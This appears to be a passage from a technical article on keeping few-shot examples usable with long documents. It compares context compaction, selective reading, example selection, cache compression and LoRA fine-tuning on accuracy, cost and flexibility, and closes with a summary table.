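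Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction loses information. In their example, a program reports coin tosses, and after enough recaps the model no longer knows the result of every toss. They propose saving the full history in a file, where the model can look up any toss. That works if the model knows what to look for. They also say their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context.

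Smaller models may have more trouble with compaction. Belcak and colleagues tested it with five open models on programming and command-line tasks. In the strictest setting, Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 68.6% to 65.0% on one programming test, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its wordy output left too little room between recaps. They didn't report results for these models on the long-input tests.

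The savings also depend on the task. At list prices, selective reading cut the cost of running GPT 5.6 Sol on AA-LCR from $37.60 to $11.60 but raised it on LongBench v2 from $79.20 to $90.20. Belcak and colleagues report savings of up to 233 times, but they assume that providers would charge up to 80% less for short contexts.

Few-shot prompting could use the same tools. The five example summaries could stay in the prompt while their transcripts sit in files, which the model could open to check how a summary treats a particular discussion. Belcak and colleagues didn't test this. The model might also never open the files, and then the examples would show only the format.

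### Fine-tuning instead of examples

Fine-tuning moves the examples from the prompt into the weights. The model then needs only the test document, so each request takes about as much computation as a zero-shot one. Documents still have to fit during both training and use, and training takes more memory.

Xiao and colleagues compared prompting with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For Llama-3.1-8B, the additional matrices took up 0.01 GB per task, compared with 3.7 GB for a cache of 30,000 example tokens. Training took over 20 minutes, while computing the cache took 10 seconds. The fine-tuned model then answered 15.8 questions per second, compared with 11.6 for the model with cached examples.

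The number of questions after which training pays for itself is

$$N=\frac{\text{training time}-\text{time to compute the cache}}{\text{time per question with examples}-\text{time per question without}}$$

With these figures, the numerator is at least 1,190 seconds and the denominator is 0.023 seconds, so training starts to save time overall after about 52,000 questions at the earliest.

Long examples add more computing time to each request, so fine-tuning can make up for its training time after fewer requests. Suppose a developer has 500 solved transcripts for Llama-3-70B. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as prefill, so 30 passes through the data would take about 19 hours at the B200 speed assumed earlier. Five cached examples add about 2.6 seconds to each summary, so the developer would recover the training time after about 26,000 summaries, or about 5,000 without prefix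 caching. Fewer passes may be enough, which would lower both numbers.

But fine-tuning usually needs more examples than prompting. With the roughly 3,000 examples that fit in 90,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model averaged 83% accuracy, while DBSA reached 90%. Fine-tuning caught up only when Xiao and colleagues used the full training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 examples. These were labelling tasks and all used one training setup, so the numbers may differ for summaries. Still, someone with only five solved transcripts has little to train on.

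A prompt is also easier to change than a fine-tuned model. If the preferred style of summary changes, or someone asks for their data to be removed, the user can replace an example and recompute the cache in seconds, while a fine-tuned model has to be retrained. With fine-tuning, an organisation with hundreds of tasks also has to store a separate set of matrices for each task and switch between them.

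| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened examples | the whole test document and the relevant passages of the examples | marking the relevant passages | a false idea of how much to select |
| Examples from the test document | the whole test document | a short extra run to write them | they show how to find facts, not how to summarise |
| DBSA or AdapShot | a large choice of examples | storage for the full cache | a poor choice, or too few examples |
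| MILO | an approximate copy of every example | about 3 points of accuracy for half the memory | larger losses on some tasks |
| Selective reading and compaction | access to the whole input | more steps and more output | missing what a search doesn't find |
| Fine-tuning | room for the test document and fast answers | training time and usually thousands of examples | weak results with little data |
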